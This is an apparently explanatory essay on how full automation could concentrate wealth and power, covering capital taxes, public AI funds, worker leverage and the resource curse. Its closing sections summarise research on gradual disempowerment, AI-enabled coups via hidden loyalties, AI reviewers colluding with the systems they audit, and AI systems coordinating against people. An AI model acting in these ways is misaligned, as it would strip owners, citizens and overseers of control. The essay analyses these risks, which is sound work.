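Inequality would be extreme even without the second premise. Economists measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient might settle at around 0.95 after full automation if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return.

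Differences in saving would push it higher. Suppose two households start with equal wealth, and both earn 50% a year, which is close to what Binder's economy could pay. One reinvests 90% of its income and the other reinvests half, so their wealth grows by 45% and 25% a year. After ten years, the first household's wealth relative to the second's is

(1.45 / 1.25)^10 ≈ 4.4

At a return of 5%, the first household would be only 1.2 times as rich as the second after ten years, and would take 77 years to become 4.4 times as rich. A fast-growing economy could therefore create a wealth gap in ten years that now takes a lifetime to develop.

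Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both households reinvest 90% but one earns 50% and the other 40%, the first is 1.9 times as rich after ten years. The rich often earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and buy investments that small savers can't.

Private companies are the most important of these investments. Some new companies grow extremely fast before they list on a stock market, while their shares still belong mostly to founders, early employees and large investors. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue, because the value of these companies increasingly lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess and that would lose value if the company published the details.

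The largest AI companies may soon be an exception. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) reported in October that public share offerings by OpenAI and Anthropic were drawing closer. Anyone with savings could then buy shares, though at a price that already includes years of growth. AI might also help small investors by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. The claim that the rich will keep earning more is therefore plausible but less certain than the claim about saving, which only requires that some people stay more patient than others.

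### What could break up large fortunes

Each generation currently builds its own wealth by saving part of its wages when young, and that capital makes the next generation of workers more productive. If wages become a negligible part of income, children's wealth will depend on what their parents had and chose to pass on, and a family that spent its fortune could never earn it back through work.

Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend 5% of their assets a year, but a foundation that earned 50% and spent 5% would still grow by 45%.

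Owners might also give a lot away. Giving every American $20,000 a year would cost about $6.8 trillion annually, or 4% of today's household wealth. If wealth grew tenfold, it would cost 0.4%. Mowshowitz also argues that once people's labour has no value, those without capital will survive only through public or private charity, but that this will cost little compared to total wealth. Gifts on this scale could end poverty while hardly slowing the growth of the largest fortunes.

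Expropriation is a more direct threat to the third premise. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would respect private property on the scale of whole galaxies, and the technology analyst Ben Thompson expects a world of abundance to change how people think about property. They are probably right that today's property law won't last for centuries unchanged, but we can't infer from this who would gain. A democratic government might seize the largest fortunes and share them, or a small group with enough force could seize those fortunes and everyone's pension funds too.

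Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objects that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, leaving humans with roughly none. In that case, Trammell and Patel's prediction about which humans inherit the economy would hardly matter.

### Relative wealth and living standards

Relative wealth can be a poor guide to how people live, as the two households show. If each starts with 100, the one that reinvests half has 931 after ten years and the other has 4,108, but the poorer household is still more than nine times as rich as when it started.

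It also still spends more each year. Its yearly spending has grown from 25 to 233, and the richer household's from 5 to 205. The richer household first spends more in the eleventh year.

Mowshowitz concludes that inequality of wealth isn't a problem in itself, and would happily accept a world where nobody ages or lacks anything, even if other people own galaxies. Patel thinks such inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone lived extremely well. The economist Tom Holden takes a position between them, arguing that we should care about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth.

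But a household with no capital doesn't share in this growth. Great wealth can also buy political power, and Mowshowitz accepts that people are often right to fear inequality for that reason.

### Taxes on capital, consumption and compute

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide, which would make the fourth premise false. Economists disagree about what governments should tax and when.

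*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) recommends taxing consumption first. Taxes on wages raise little once wages are a small part of income. A constant tax on consumption falls on both wages and existing wealth without discouraging saving. But it does little to stop wealth from concentrating. If the two households above each paid 20% of their spending in tax, the one that spends half its income would pay 10% of its income, and the one that spends a tenth would pay 2%.

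The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI services that people buy for themselves, such as home cleaning by robots. They would mostly avoid taxing compute or robots that businesses use, since that would discourage investment.

Korinek and Lockwood reverse this advice for a later stage, in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. They reserve the term AGI for these systems. A tax on human consumption would then miss much of the economy, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With different assumptions about saving, and a net return of 20%, it is about 11%.

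A flat tax of this size would raise a lot of money but hardly reduce the gap between owners. If both households paid 4% of their capital each year, the patient one would be 4.0 times as rich as the other after ten years, instead of 4.4 times. That is why Trammell and Patel want rates that rise with wealth.

The main weakness of a capital tax is that capital can move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and the investor puts all new returns into the other. At a 5% return, the country with the lower tax would take more than eight years to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the one that raised it. At 50%, it would take one year. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's factories, because they wouldn't need to be near skilled workers.

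Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax could lead people to save less, which would leave workers with fewer machines and lower their wages. This concern matters while workers and machines still depend on each other, but it is less convincing when returns are very high. A tax that took half of a 50% return would leave savers with 25%, far more than the 3–5% they require. Growth would still slow because there would be less money to reinvest.

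Governments already struggle to tax the very rich. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance* (2026) cites the economist Gabriel Zucman's finding that the ultra-rich in France pay an effective tax rate of 13%, while the middle classes pay around 50%. Inheritance taxes might do less to discourage saving, since about half of what people leave is money they had expected to need later in life. Mowshowitz replies that the very rich may stop dying, in which case inheritance taxes would not apply to them.

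A government that taxes capital to fund services or payments gives people a right to income but no control over the capital. Trammell and Patel prefer redistributing the capital itself, which would give people both.

### Public wealth funds

A government could take a share of AI companies instead of taxing their income each year. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund that AI companies would help pay for, according to The Next Web (2026). The Decoder reported that the fund would pay its proceeds directly to citizens and that OpenAI also supported higher capital gains taxes for top earners. In June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out.

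Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a much more ambitious bill that month. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest American AI companies, payable in shares. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a yearly payout of 5% would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That is less than a week's pay for the average worker. To pay each person $20,000 a year, the fund would have to grow about twentyfold.

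Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a kind of insurance, because they would pay the most if AI transformed the economy, just as wages and the taxes on them shrank. If AI stalled, the shares would pay little, but people would still have their wages. A fund gives this protection only if it owns the companies that end up earning the profits. If competition moved profits from AI developers to power companies and machine makers, Sanders's fund would not receive them. A fund that owned part of every large company would be safer.

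The government could get the shares through a one-time tax on existing wealth. The tax wouldn't discourage investment that has already been made, but investors may expect the government to impose it again. Korinek and Lockwood consider such taxes impractical for this reason. The government could avoid the problem by buying shares at market prices, but it would need the money to do so.

Sanders's bill would give the public control rights as well as income, whereas a fund that held non-voting shares would provide only income. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. Citizens would not vote in the companies directly, so their influence would depend on elections.

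Critics worry about how owning AI companies would affect the government. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation. Both concerns are reasonable, because a government that depends on AI profits would lose money by restraining the companies. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey that found 69% support for moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund.

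### Shares and cash for everyone

Governments could also give the shares to individuals. Korinek and Lockwood call this Universal Basic Capital, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions universal capital accounts as one option in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

People who own shares directly can usually vote them, so this could provide both kinds of rights. But millions of small shareholders would find it hard to act together, and if a fund manager held the shares for them, the manager would probably cast the votes.

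The larger problem is that people could sell their shares. Someone who sold them to pay a debt would have no wages to buy them back with, and equal ownership could become very unequal within a generation. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. An account that paid dividends but couldn't be sold would prevent this, but it would give people less say over their own property.

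Cash payments are simpler. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reported that Elon Musk has called for "universal high income" cheques from the federal government. He argues that growth from robots would prevent inflation. That may be true of things robots can make, but it is less likely for land in popular places, where higher incomes would mostly raise prices. Amodei suggests funding a basic income by taxing capital gains or relevant companies.

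Cash payments give people only a right to income. Recipients own nothing that produces the money, so they depend on the government continuing to collect and pay it. Windfall clauses, in which AI companies promise to share exceptionally large profits, also give people income without ownership. These promises are voluntary, and a company has the strongest reason to abandon them when the promised share is largest.

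### Countries that own little of the industry

Most of these proposals would share wealth within one country. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods could make their many workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear when machines no longer need workers. Countries' incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

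Suppose one country has $500,000 of capital per person and another has $50,000. If both earn 50% a year on it and reinvest 90% of those earnings, each has 41 times as much after ten years, and the first is still ten times as rich. But people in the poorer country need a larger share of their income to live on. If they can reinvest only half, the first country ends up 44 times as rich.

A poor country might attract foreign-owned robot factories, but the profits would go to their owners. The host would receive only taxes and payments for land and resources, and competition from other countries would keep the taxes low. Natural resources would help some countries, as oil has helped the Gulf states attract data centres. But income from natural resources is only about 5% of the world total, and foreigners already own much of poor countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

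Sharing the proceeds internationally would require far more money than current proposals offer. Sanders's fund would pay out about $350 billion a year at first, and only to people in America. If that money were divided among everyone in the world, each person would get a little over $40 a year.

A worldwide capital tax could raise much more, but some countries would gain by staying out. Today, large economies can threaten tax havens with sanctions, as the United States did in 2010 to make Switzerland give up its banking secrecy. In an automated economy, a haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew the countries trying to punish it. Trammell and Patel hope that AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they consider redistribution between countries even more utopian than a global tax.

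Governments could instead buy shares in foreign AI and robot companies before full automation. The shares would provide income for their citizens without requiring a treaty, and perhaps some votes in the companies. But the countries that most need this income have the least money to invest, and the governments where the companies operate could still tax the profits or seize the shares.

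## Bargaining power when labour is no longer needed

Shares in automated factories would protect people only while the government respected their ownership. Governments now have a practical reason to treat citizens reasonably well, because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Full automation would weaken that reason, so control of the economy would depend partly on what ordinary people could still withhold.

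### What people can withhold

A party's bargaining power depends on the next best substitute for what it provides. Suppose an hour of someone's work is worth $40 to a company. If nobody else can do the work, the company would pay up to $40 an hour to end a strike. If a machine can do it for $13 an hour, the company would pay no more than that. The machine's cost caps wages with or without a strike.

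People can withhold several things besides work.

| What people can withhold | Who would miss it today | Who would miss it after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Employers | Almost nobody, except customers who want a human |
| Taxes on wages | Governments | Few governments, since wages would be a small part of income |
| Military service | Governments | Few governments, once machines can fight |
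| Purchases | Companies | Companies that sell to the public, if people still have an income |
| Votes | Politicians | Politicians, while elections decide who governs |
| Land and permission to build | Developers | Developers, if good sites are scarce |
| Consent to be governed | Rulers | Rulers who can't police everyone with machines |

Work, taxes and military service give people leverage even over a government that breaks its own laws, because that government still needs food, money and soldiers. Votes and land titles are less secure, because they work only if officials count the votes and courts uphold the titles. A boycott could still hurt a company, but people who lived on government payments couldn't threaten the government with one.

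Consent is the hardest source of bargaining power to judge. Rulers have always needed police and soldiers who obey them, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. If machines did the policing, a ruler would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Automation would therefore leave people mostly with leverage that depends on working institutions, and with much less to use if those institutions failed.

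### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states which no longer need their people will stop investing in them. In their view, powerful organisations treat people well partly out of self-interest. States build schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax, and Silicon Valley companies do their programmers' laundry because they need programmers. Governments also fear their citizens, who can vote them out or rebel. Drago and Laine accept that moral change and growing wealth also made states kinder, but think people underrate the role of incentives.

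If AI replaced labour, investing in people would no longer bring a financial return. A state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and the firms that use AI, and educating a citizen would add nothing to its revenue. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for schools. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other countries came to depend on revenue from AI as these two depend on oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the "intelligence curse" was taking hold.

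They expect governments to have less to fear as well, because AI could detect almost any serious opposition and cheap drones could defeat an uprising.

The argument also depends on incentives overriding laws and values in the long run. Drago and Laine give the example of ancient warfare, where bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and held power. Ironworking later let states arm a large part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. States that refuse to adapt to such changes risk losing to those that do.

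Binder also argues that full automation could let every ruler ignore their people, as rulers who rely on oil revenue already can. He notes that Leontief expected machines to replace workers just as engines had replaced the horses that pulled ploughs and carried cavalry. But Binder doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He estimates that within about a decade of full automation, the same machines could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American.

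How far a generous state would fall behind its rivals depends on how it shares its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, so once output had grown fourfold, today's living standard would take only a fifth of it. Suppose two states have reached that point, and each would double its output every year if it reinvested everything. One reinvests everything, while the other gives some of its output to its people. If the second state always gives them a fifth of its output, its rival's economy is four times as large after ten years. If it gives them a fixed amount each year, equal to a fifth of its initial output, its rival's economy never gets more than 25% larger, which is a lead of about four months.

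Once output had grown severalfold, maintaining today's living standard would take a much smaller share of it, so competition would be a poor reason to let people starve. Competitive pressure to cut support would be much stronger early on, when that living standard would still take most of what the economy produced.

### Oil and democracy

Researchers can test the comparison with oil states, which draws on Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 observation that governments with oil money can expand without taxing their citizens and so depend on them less. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, recount how later scholars turned this into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

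Most studies support some version of the idea. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviewed this research and found robust evidence that oil helps autocracies survive. It cites a meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Results are mixed for countries that were already democratic. Some studies find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no such effect, and others find that the effect depends on a country's wealth and institutions.

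Oil states might be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. To account for this, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Many of their estimates suggested that resources helped democracy.

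In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. They think this is because foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts.

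This explanation fits the theory well, since oil money can't free a government from its taxpayers if the government never receives it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) later tested the idea in reverse in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, using 36 countries where oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of that could be a general trend, but democracy scores had still risen by about nine points out of 100 relative to the trend among these countries after 15 years. Government revenue fell after the peak, while pro-democracy protests became more common and elections more competitive.

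Smith and Waldner argue that the resource curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and point out that Mexico and Indonesia became democratic despite being major oil producers. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that non-tax revenue has helped some autocrats stay in power, but gives much less reason to expect it to turn an established democracy into an autocracy.

The comparison with oil states may be too mild. Drago and Laine point out that oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and that an oil state still needs people to run its government and army. Neither limit would apply to a fully automated state.

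The change in the 1970s also matters for proposals to give the public a stake in AI companies. A public fund that paid its profits into the government's budget could free the government from relying on taxpayers, much as a national oil company does. A fund that had to pay its profits directly to citizens would carry less of this risk.

### Soldiers, strikers and the vote

Rulers who don't need taxpayers sometimes look after their people anyway. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

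Eibl and Hertog (2024), in *From Rents to Welfare*, explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's rulers faced subversive movements in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. The population had leverage because it could threaten their rule, even though the state hardly needed its taxes. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take concessions back once the threat has passed, and that AI might prevent such threats from arising.

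Fear of revolution also seems to have helped Europeans win the vote. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) used revolutionary events in nearby countries from 1820 to 1938 to measure how threatened a government was likely to feel. One more such event raised the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries by about two percentage points and the odds of a major voting reform by 75%.

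Governments also extended the vote when they needed soldiers. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) compared countries where some men still couldn't vote.

| Situation | Estimated chance that more men gain the vote in a given year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | about 1.5% |
| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% |

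In 1917, Canada needed conscripts for an unpopular war and gave the vote to everyone serving in its armed forces, including female nurses. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that governments make such bargains because conscripts fight well only if they have something to gain. The effect seems to be quite narrow, however. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and democratic reforms other than extending the vote, and conscript armies did not protect democracies from coups. Their estimate also rests on only 47 extensions of the vote.

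In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) found that movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to bring democracy, while peasant movements rarely did. In their journal article, *Who Revolts?*, the result for industrial workers is very robust, but the evidence for middle-class movements is mixed.

Dahlum and her co-authors emphasise that industrial workers can organise through unions, international labour networks and political parties. If organisation was what mattered, people without jobs might be able to organise in other ways. But industrial workers could also stop production, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two. The failure of peasant movements suggests that large numbers may not be enough.

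### Whether rights outlast the need for people

This history supports the claim that people gained rights when rulers needed or feared them, but it doesn't show that they will lose those rights when the need disappears. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960, and nobody lost the vote as a result.

Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work and armies don't recruit them, but politicians in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Their votes seem to be enough to protect them, though they also have the support of workers, who expect to retire one day and would object if the government broke its promises to the old. Their success is good evidence that a democracy can serve a large group that doesn't work, but weaker evidence that it would do so if hardly anyone worked.

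Norway shows that a whole country can share income from a resource. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine accept that good government spared Norway the resource curse, but doubt that many other countries could do the same. When Norway discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had little corruption and a competent civil service.

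That should encourage rich democracies, because their institutions would also predate the new source of wealth. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) found something similar in 100 developing countries, where oil appeared to harm democracy when they did not account for earlier institutions. In a more recent test, Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not transformed its politics as the resource curse predicts, though the effects could take longer to appear.

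None of these countries shows what would happen under full automation. About 70% of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and the country still needs its teachers, soldiers and engineers. Some countries have kept good institutions despite a large income from oil, but none has yet had to keep them when it no longer needed its people's work.

People could also use their leverage now to obtain something that would last after that leverage is gone. In the theory that Aidt and Jensen tested, a frightened elite can promise money but stop paying once the threat has passed. Extending the vote is more credible because it hands over power permanently. This suggests that workers who still have leverage should prefer voting shares or constitutional rights to cash payments. Such shares and rights would not be completely safe, but a government would probably find it harder to dispossess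 millions of voting owners than to cancel a benefit.

### The votes against data centres

In November 2026, American voters used leverage that doesn't depend on their jobs. Towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centre construction, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centres lost 40 of these votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026).

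Voters worried about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) also mentions pollution. These are problems people can see near their homes. The results don't show whether the same people would vote to keep control over an automated economy whose effects were harder to see.

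The campaign has also reached state politics. Texas's senator-elect, James Talarico, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which could cost a projected $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

Some earlier local votes had more force than others. Monterey Park, California, banned data centres in June with 88% of the vote, and only another popular vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. In September, Nottingham, New Hampshire, approved a pause by 1,335 votes to 143. But the pause lasts only 12 months, and the developer had already withdrawn its proposal, according to Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters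 overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a measure in April that restricts future data centres, but the city already has a large project, as Katzenberger (2026) reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*.

Local votes have limited power mainly because a developer can build elsewhere. If a company needs 20 sites and has 100 suitable ones, it can still build all 20 after 40 refusals. If 85 places refuse, the company can't build everything it planned, and the remaining 15 can demand a lot for their permission. Local votes become powerful only when many places refuse or when a state sets the rules for all of them. Even then, construction can move to a neighbouring state, as Binder argues about robots.

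A state or federal government could also override a town's decision. Voters have the most leverage before a company builds, because closing a working data centre would mean confronting everyone who already depends on it.

### Leverage that rises before it falls

Workers may gain bargaining power before they become unnecessary. During the construction boom, builders, electricians and chip technicians would be especially hard to replace. A strike by a few thousand of them could delay investments worth many billions of dollars.

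These workers might not use their leverage on anyone else's behalf. If there are five million of them in the United States, paying each an extra $50,000 a year would cost $250 billion, less than 4% of the $6.8 trillion needed to give every American $20,000. Investors would therefore much rather settle with the workers they need. Office workers, whom AI might replace first, would then have lost their leverage without gaining any from the boom.

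AI could also weaken individual workers while industry still needed manual labour. A technician who repairs a machine by following an AI's instructions through an earpiece is easier to replace than one who knows how to repair it. Such workers' bargaining power would depend on acting together, because their employer could easily replace any one of them.

Nobody would know exactly when workers had lost their leverage. An industry might become able to run without people long before anyone tried it, as with Cotra's adequacy threshold. A strike would test this, but if the machines kept production going, the strikers would find out too late. High pay during the boom could also make lasting guarantees seem less urgent. People who want such guarantees should therefore try to get them while workers are scarce, even if forecasts of full automation still differ by decades.

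### Bargaining between states

Governments could also gain or lose leverage very quickly. If two economies are the same size and one begins doubling every year two years before the other, it will produce four times as much by the time the other begins, and will keep that ratio while both grow at the same rate. At 3% growth a year, the same lead would make it only about 6% larger.

Binder stresses that an automated economy would need no human workers to make weapons and fewer and fewer soldiers to use them, so a country with a small population could outgun a much larger one. A country with a tenth of its rival's output could catch up in three years and four months if its own output doubled every year and its rival's had not yet started to grow.

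The advantage would grow more slowly at first. On Binder's path for electricity, the first doubling takes four years and the second takes two. If two equal countries followed this path but one started two years earlier, the leader would have twice the other's electricity six years after it started. It would have four times as much only once both were doubling every year.

Even so, one country might eventually outproduce the rest of the world. If it made a quarter of the world's output and doubled every year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would overtake their combined output in about 20 months. Davidson and MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* and consider whether an authoritarian country could win the industrial race after losing the race to AGI. It could hold down consumption to invest more and ignore towns that didn't want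 data centres. Democracies might then feel pressure to do the same.

More output wouldn't guarantee control over other countries. A nuclear-armed state could still threaten terrible damage to a rival with four times its industry, unless the rival used that industry to build an effective defence. Other countries could also refuse to sell what the leader needs. The Netherlands has this leverage through ASML, and Taiwan through TSMC. The leverage would last only until the leader could make those products itself, so these countries, like the electricians, would do best to bargain early.

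Countries outside the supply chain would have much less to bargain with, because an automated economy would need neither their cheap labour nor their markets. Even those with scarce resources might have to accept a much stronger buyer's terms. Their people might also find it harder to leave. Drago and Laine expect rich countries to admit fewer immigrants once immigrants' work no longer adds to the economy.

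## Whether people or AI systems would control production

Governments and shareholders can bargain over automated factories only if they can decide what the factories do. Today owners usually have that power, because managers who ignore them can lose their jobs. Owners might lose it if AI made the decisions and nobody could understand its reasons.

### Owning a company without controlling it

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 shareholders, several mines and fabs, and no human managers below the board, AI systems choose suppliers, set prices and plan investments. Every month they send the board a proposal, such as selling a copper mine to pay for two fabs, with a justification that no director can check. The company lost money each time the directors overruled a proposal, so they have stopped doing it. The board can still switch the systems off, but it would have to replace them with another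 company's AI, which the directors would understand no better.

These shareholders have legal ownership but not effective control. Owners have effective control if they can recognise a decision that goes against their wishes and can change it without unacceptable losses.

People can delegate a lot without losing control in this sense. Airline passengers can't fly the plane, but they choose where to go and would notice if they landed in the wrong city. Similarly, the shareholders can easily check this year's dividend, but they would find it much harder to check whether a twenty-year investment plan serves their interests. By the time they discovered that it didn't, the company might have no other way to operate.

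### Many people, a few people or AI systems

Effective control over an automated economy could end up in very different hands.

| Who has effective control | What this would look like | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Many people | Voters and shareholders set goals for the factories and can tell whether AI systems pursue them | People stop checking, or a small group takes over |
| A small group of people | A few executives or officials command AI systems that obey only them | Rivals, courts or insiders, if they still have leverage |
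| AI systems | AI makes decisions that people can neither judge nor reverse | Possibly nothing, once machines no longer need people |

Legal ownership doesn't determine which of these happens. A public fund owned by every citizen would spread control widely if citizens decided how its companies behaved. If AI managers cast the fund's votes and nobody could assess their choices, AI would have control even though citizens owned the fund. A small group could also lose control by relying on AI for all its information and plans.

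Who would control production initially depends partly on which work AI automates first. If better software alone brings very rapid progress, Forethought expects power to concentrate among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. If progress also requires better chips, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share that power. If it requires many more factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, would have more power. Slower progress that depends on physical production would therefore probably divide power among more parties, at least at first.

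### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system ever rebelled. The economy serves people now partly because it depends on them. Companies grow coffee because people will pay for it, and people can pay mainly because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP. People also steer companies deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and laws, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence on human work and thought may matter more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

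Competition then rewards companies that hand decisions to AI. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI decide everything and grows by 50% a year, while the other waits for human approval and grows by 40%. After ten years, the first is about twice as large. Managers at the second company may prefer human oversight, but their investors will notice the slower growth.

As more companies hand work and decisions to AI, the economy depends less on people. Workers receive a smaller share of income, so they have less influence as customers, and automated companies sell more to each other. People also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it harder to take the decisions back. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and persuasion to weaken the laws that might have slowed the process. Governments that no longer rely on citizens' work have less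 reason to resist.

People could lose control of production without anyone seizing it, through changes that are each legal, profitable and even popular. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little influence over an economy that mostly serves AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because companies stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on.

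One reply is that the faster company's shareholders don't lose control just by letting AI make the decisions, as long as it does exactly what they want. They could still tell it to slow the company's growth or to explain its plans in terms they can follow.

Loyal AI would solve much of the problem for each owner, but not necessarily for owners as a group. Twenty boat owners with perfectly obedient crews can still empty a lake of fish, because each gains by catching more before the others do. Competition between owners of loyal AI could likewise produce an economy that none of them wanted. AI might help them negotiate and enforce an agreement to avoid this. But people who own nothing would have no AI negotiating for them, so loyal AI would protect them much less than it would protect owners.

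AI could also strengthen oversight. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a day, and ten of them harm its owners. A person who examines 20 at random has about a 2% chance of seeing a harmful one. An AI reviewer could examine all 10,000. If it missed one harmful decision in ten, it would catch nine a day. Adding a second, equally accurate reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the first's would reduce the share of harmful decisions missed from 10% to 1%.

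If the two reviewers had the same blind spots, though, the second would add almost nothing. The reviewers might also cooperate with the systems they were supposed to check. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* similarly argues that dividing ownership of AI among rival companies and governments doesn't create a balance of power if the AI systems share goals that people don't have and are willing to coordinate.

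Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that competition pushes towards handing over control, but a weaker one that people would let the process finish. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. The votes against data centres suggest that people may interrupt it for reasons other than disempowerment, long before they lose the ability to. Interrupting it would be harder if the economy kept growing and most people's lives kept improving, because relative disempowerment could look like success.

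### Control by a few people

Loyal AI could also help a few people take control from everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might otherwise refuse to take part in a coup. Leaders might replace staff with AI that obeys only them, developers might build hidden loyalties into systems that others then adopt, or a small group might keep the most capable AI for itself. The proposed defences include AI that refuses to help with illegal seizures of power, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to capable AI for several independent parties.

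AI that follows every order is less likely to take control for itself, but more useful to someone who wants to rule alone. AI that refuses unlawful orders would be safer in both respects. But someone would have to write the rules for refusal, and if people disputed which government was lawful, those rules could determine who won.

A small group could also gain control of production without breaking any law. A founder who owns 10% of a company's shares has 53% of the votes if each of those shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. Today the founder also needs thousands of employees, who can object or leave. A fully automated company wouldn't need them, so the voting rule might be the only remaining limit on the founder's control.

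Giving more people access to powerful AI would reduce this concentration but create other risks. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* opposes control of the economy by any company or oligopoly, but also warns against a world in which any malicious individual could easily harm thousands or millions of people. How widely to share an AI system therefore depends a lot on what it can do. Broad access is much easier to defend for a system that plans factories than for one that designs weapons.

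### While machines still need people

People would keep some leverage over AI for as long as it needed them to run mines, factories and power grids. As Planned Obsolescence points out, AI systems that killed everyone before they could manage without human workers would also destroy themselves. So even AI that didn't care about people would have a reason to keep enough of them alive to do this work.

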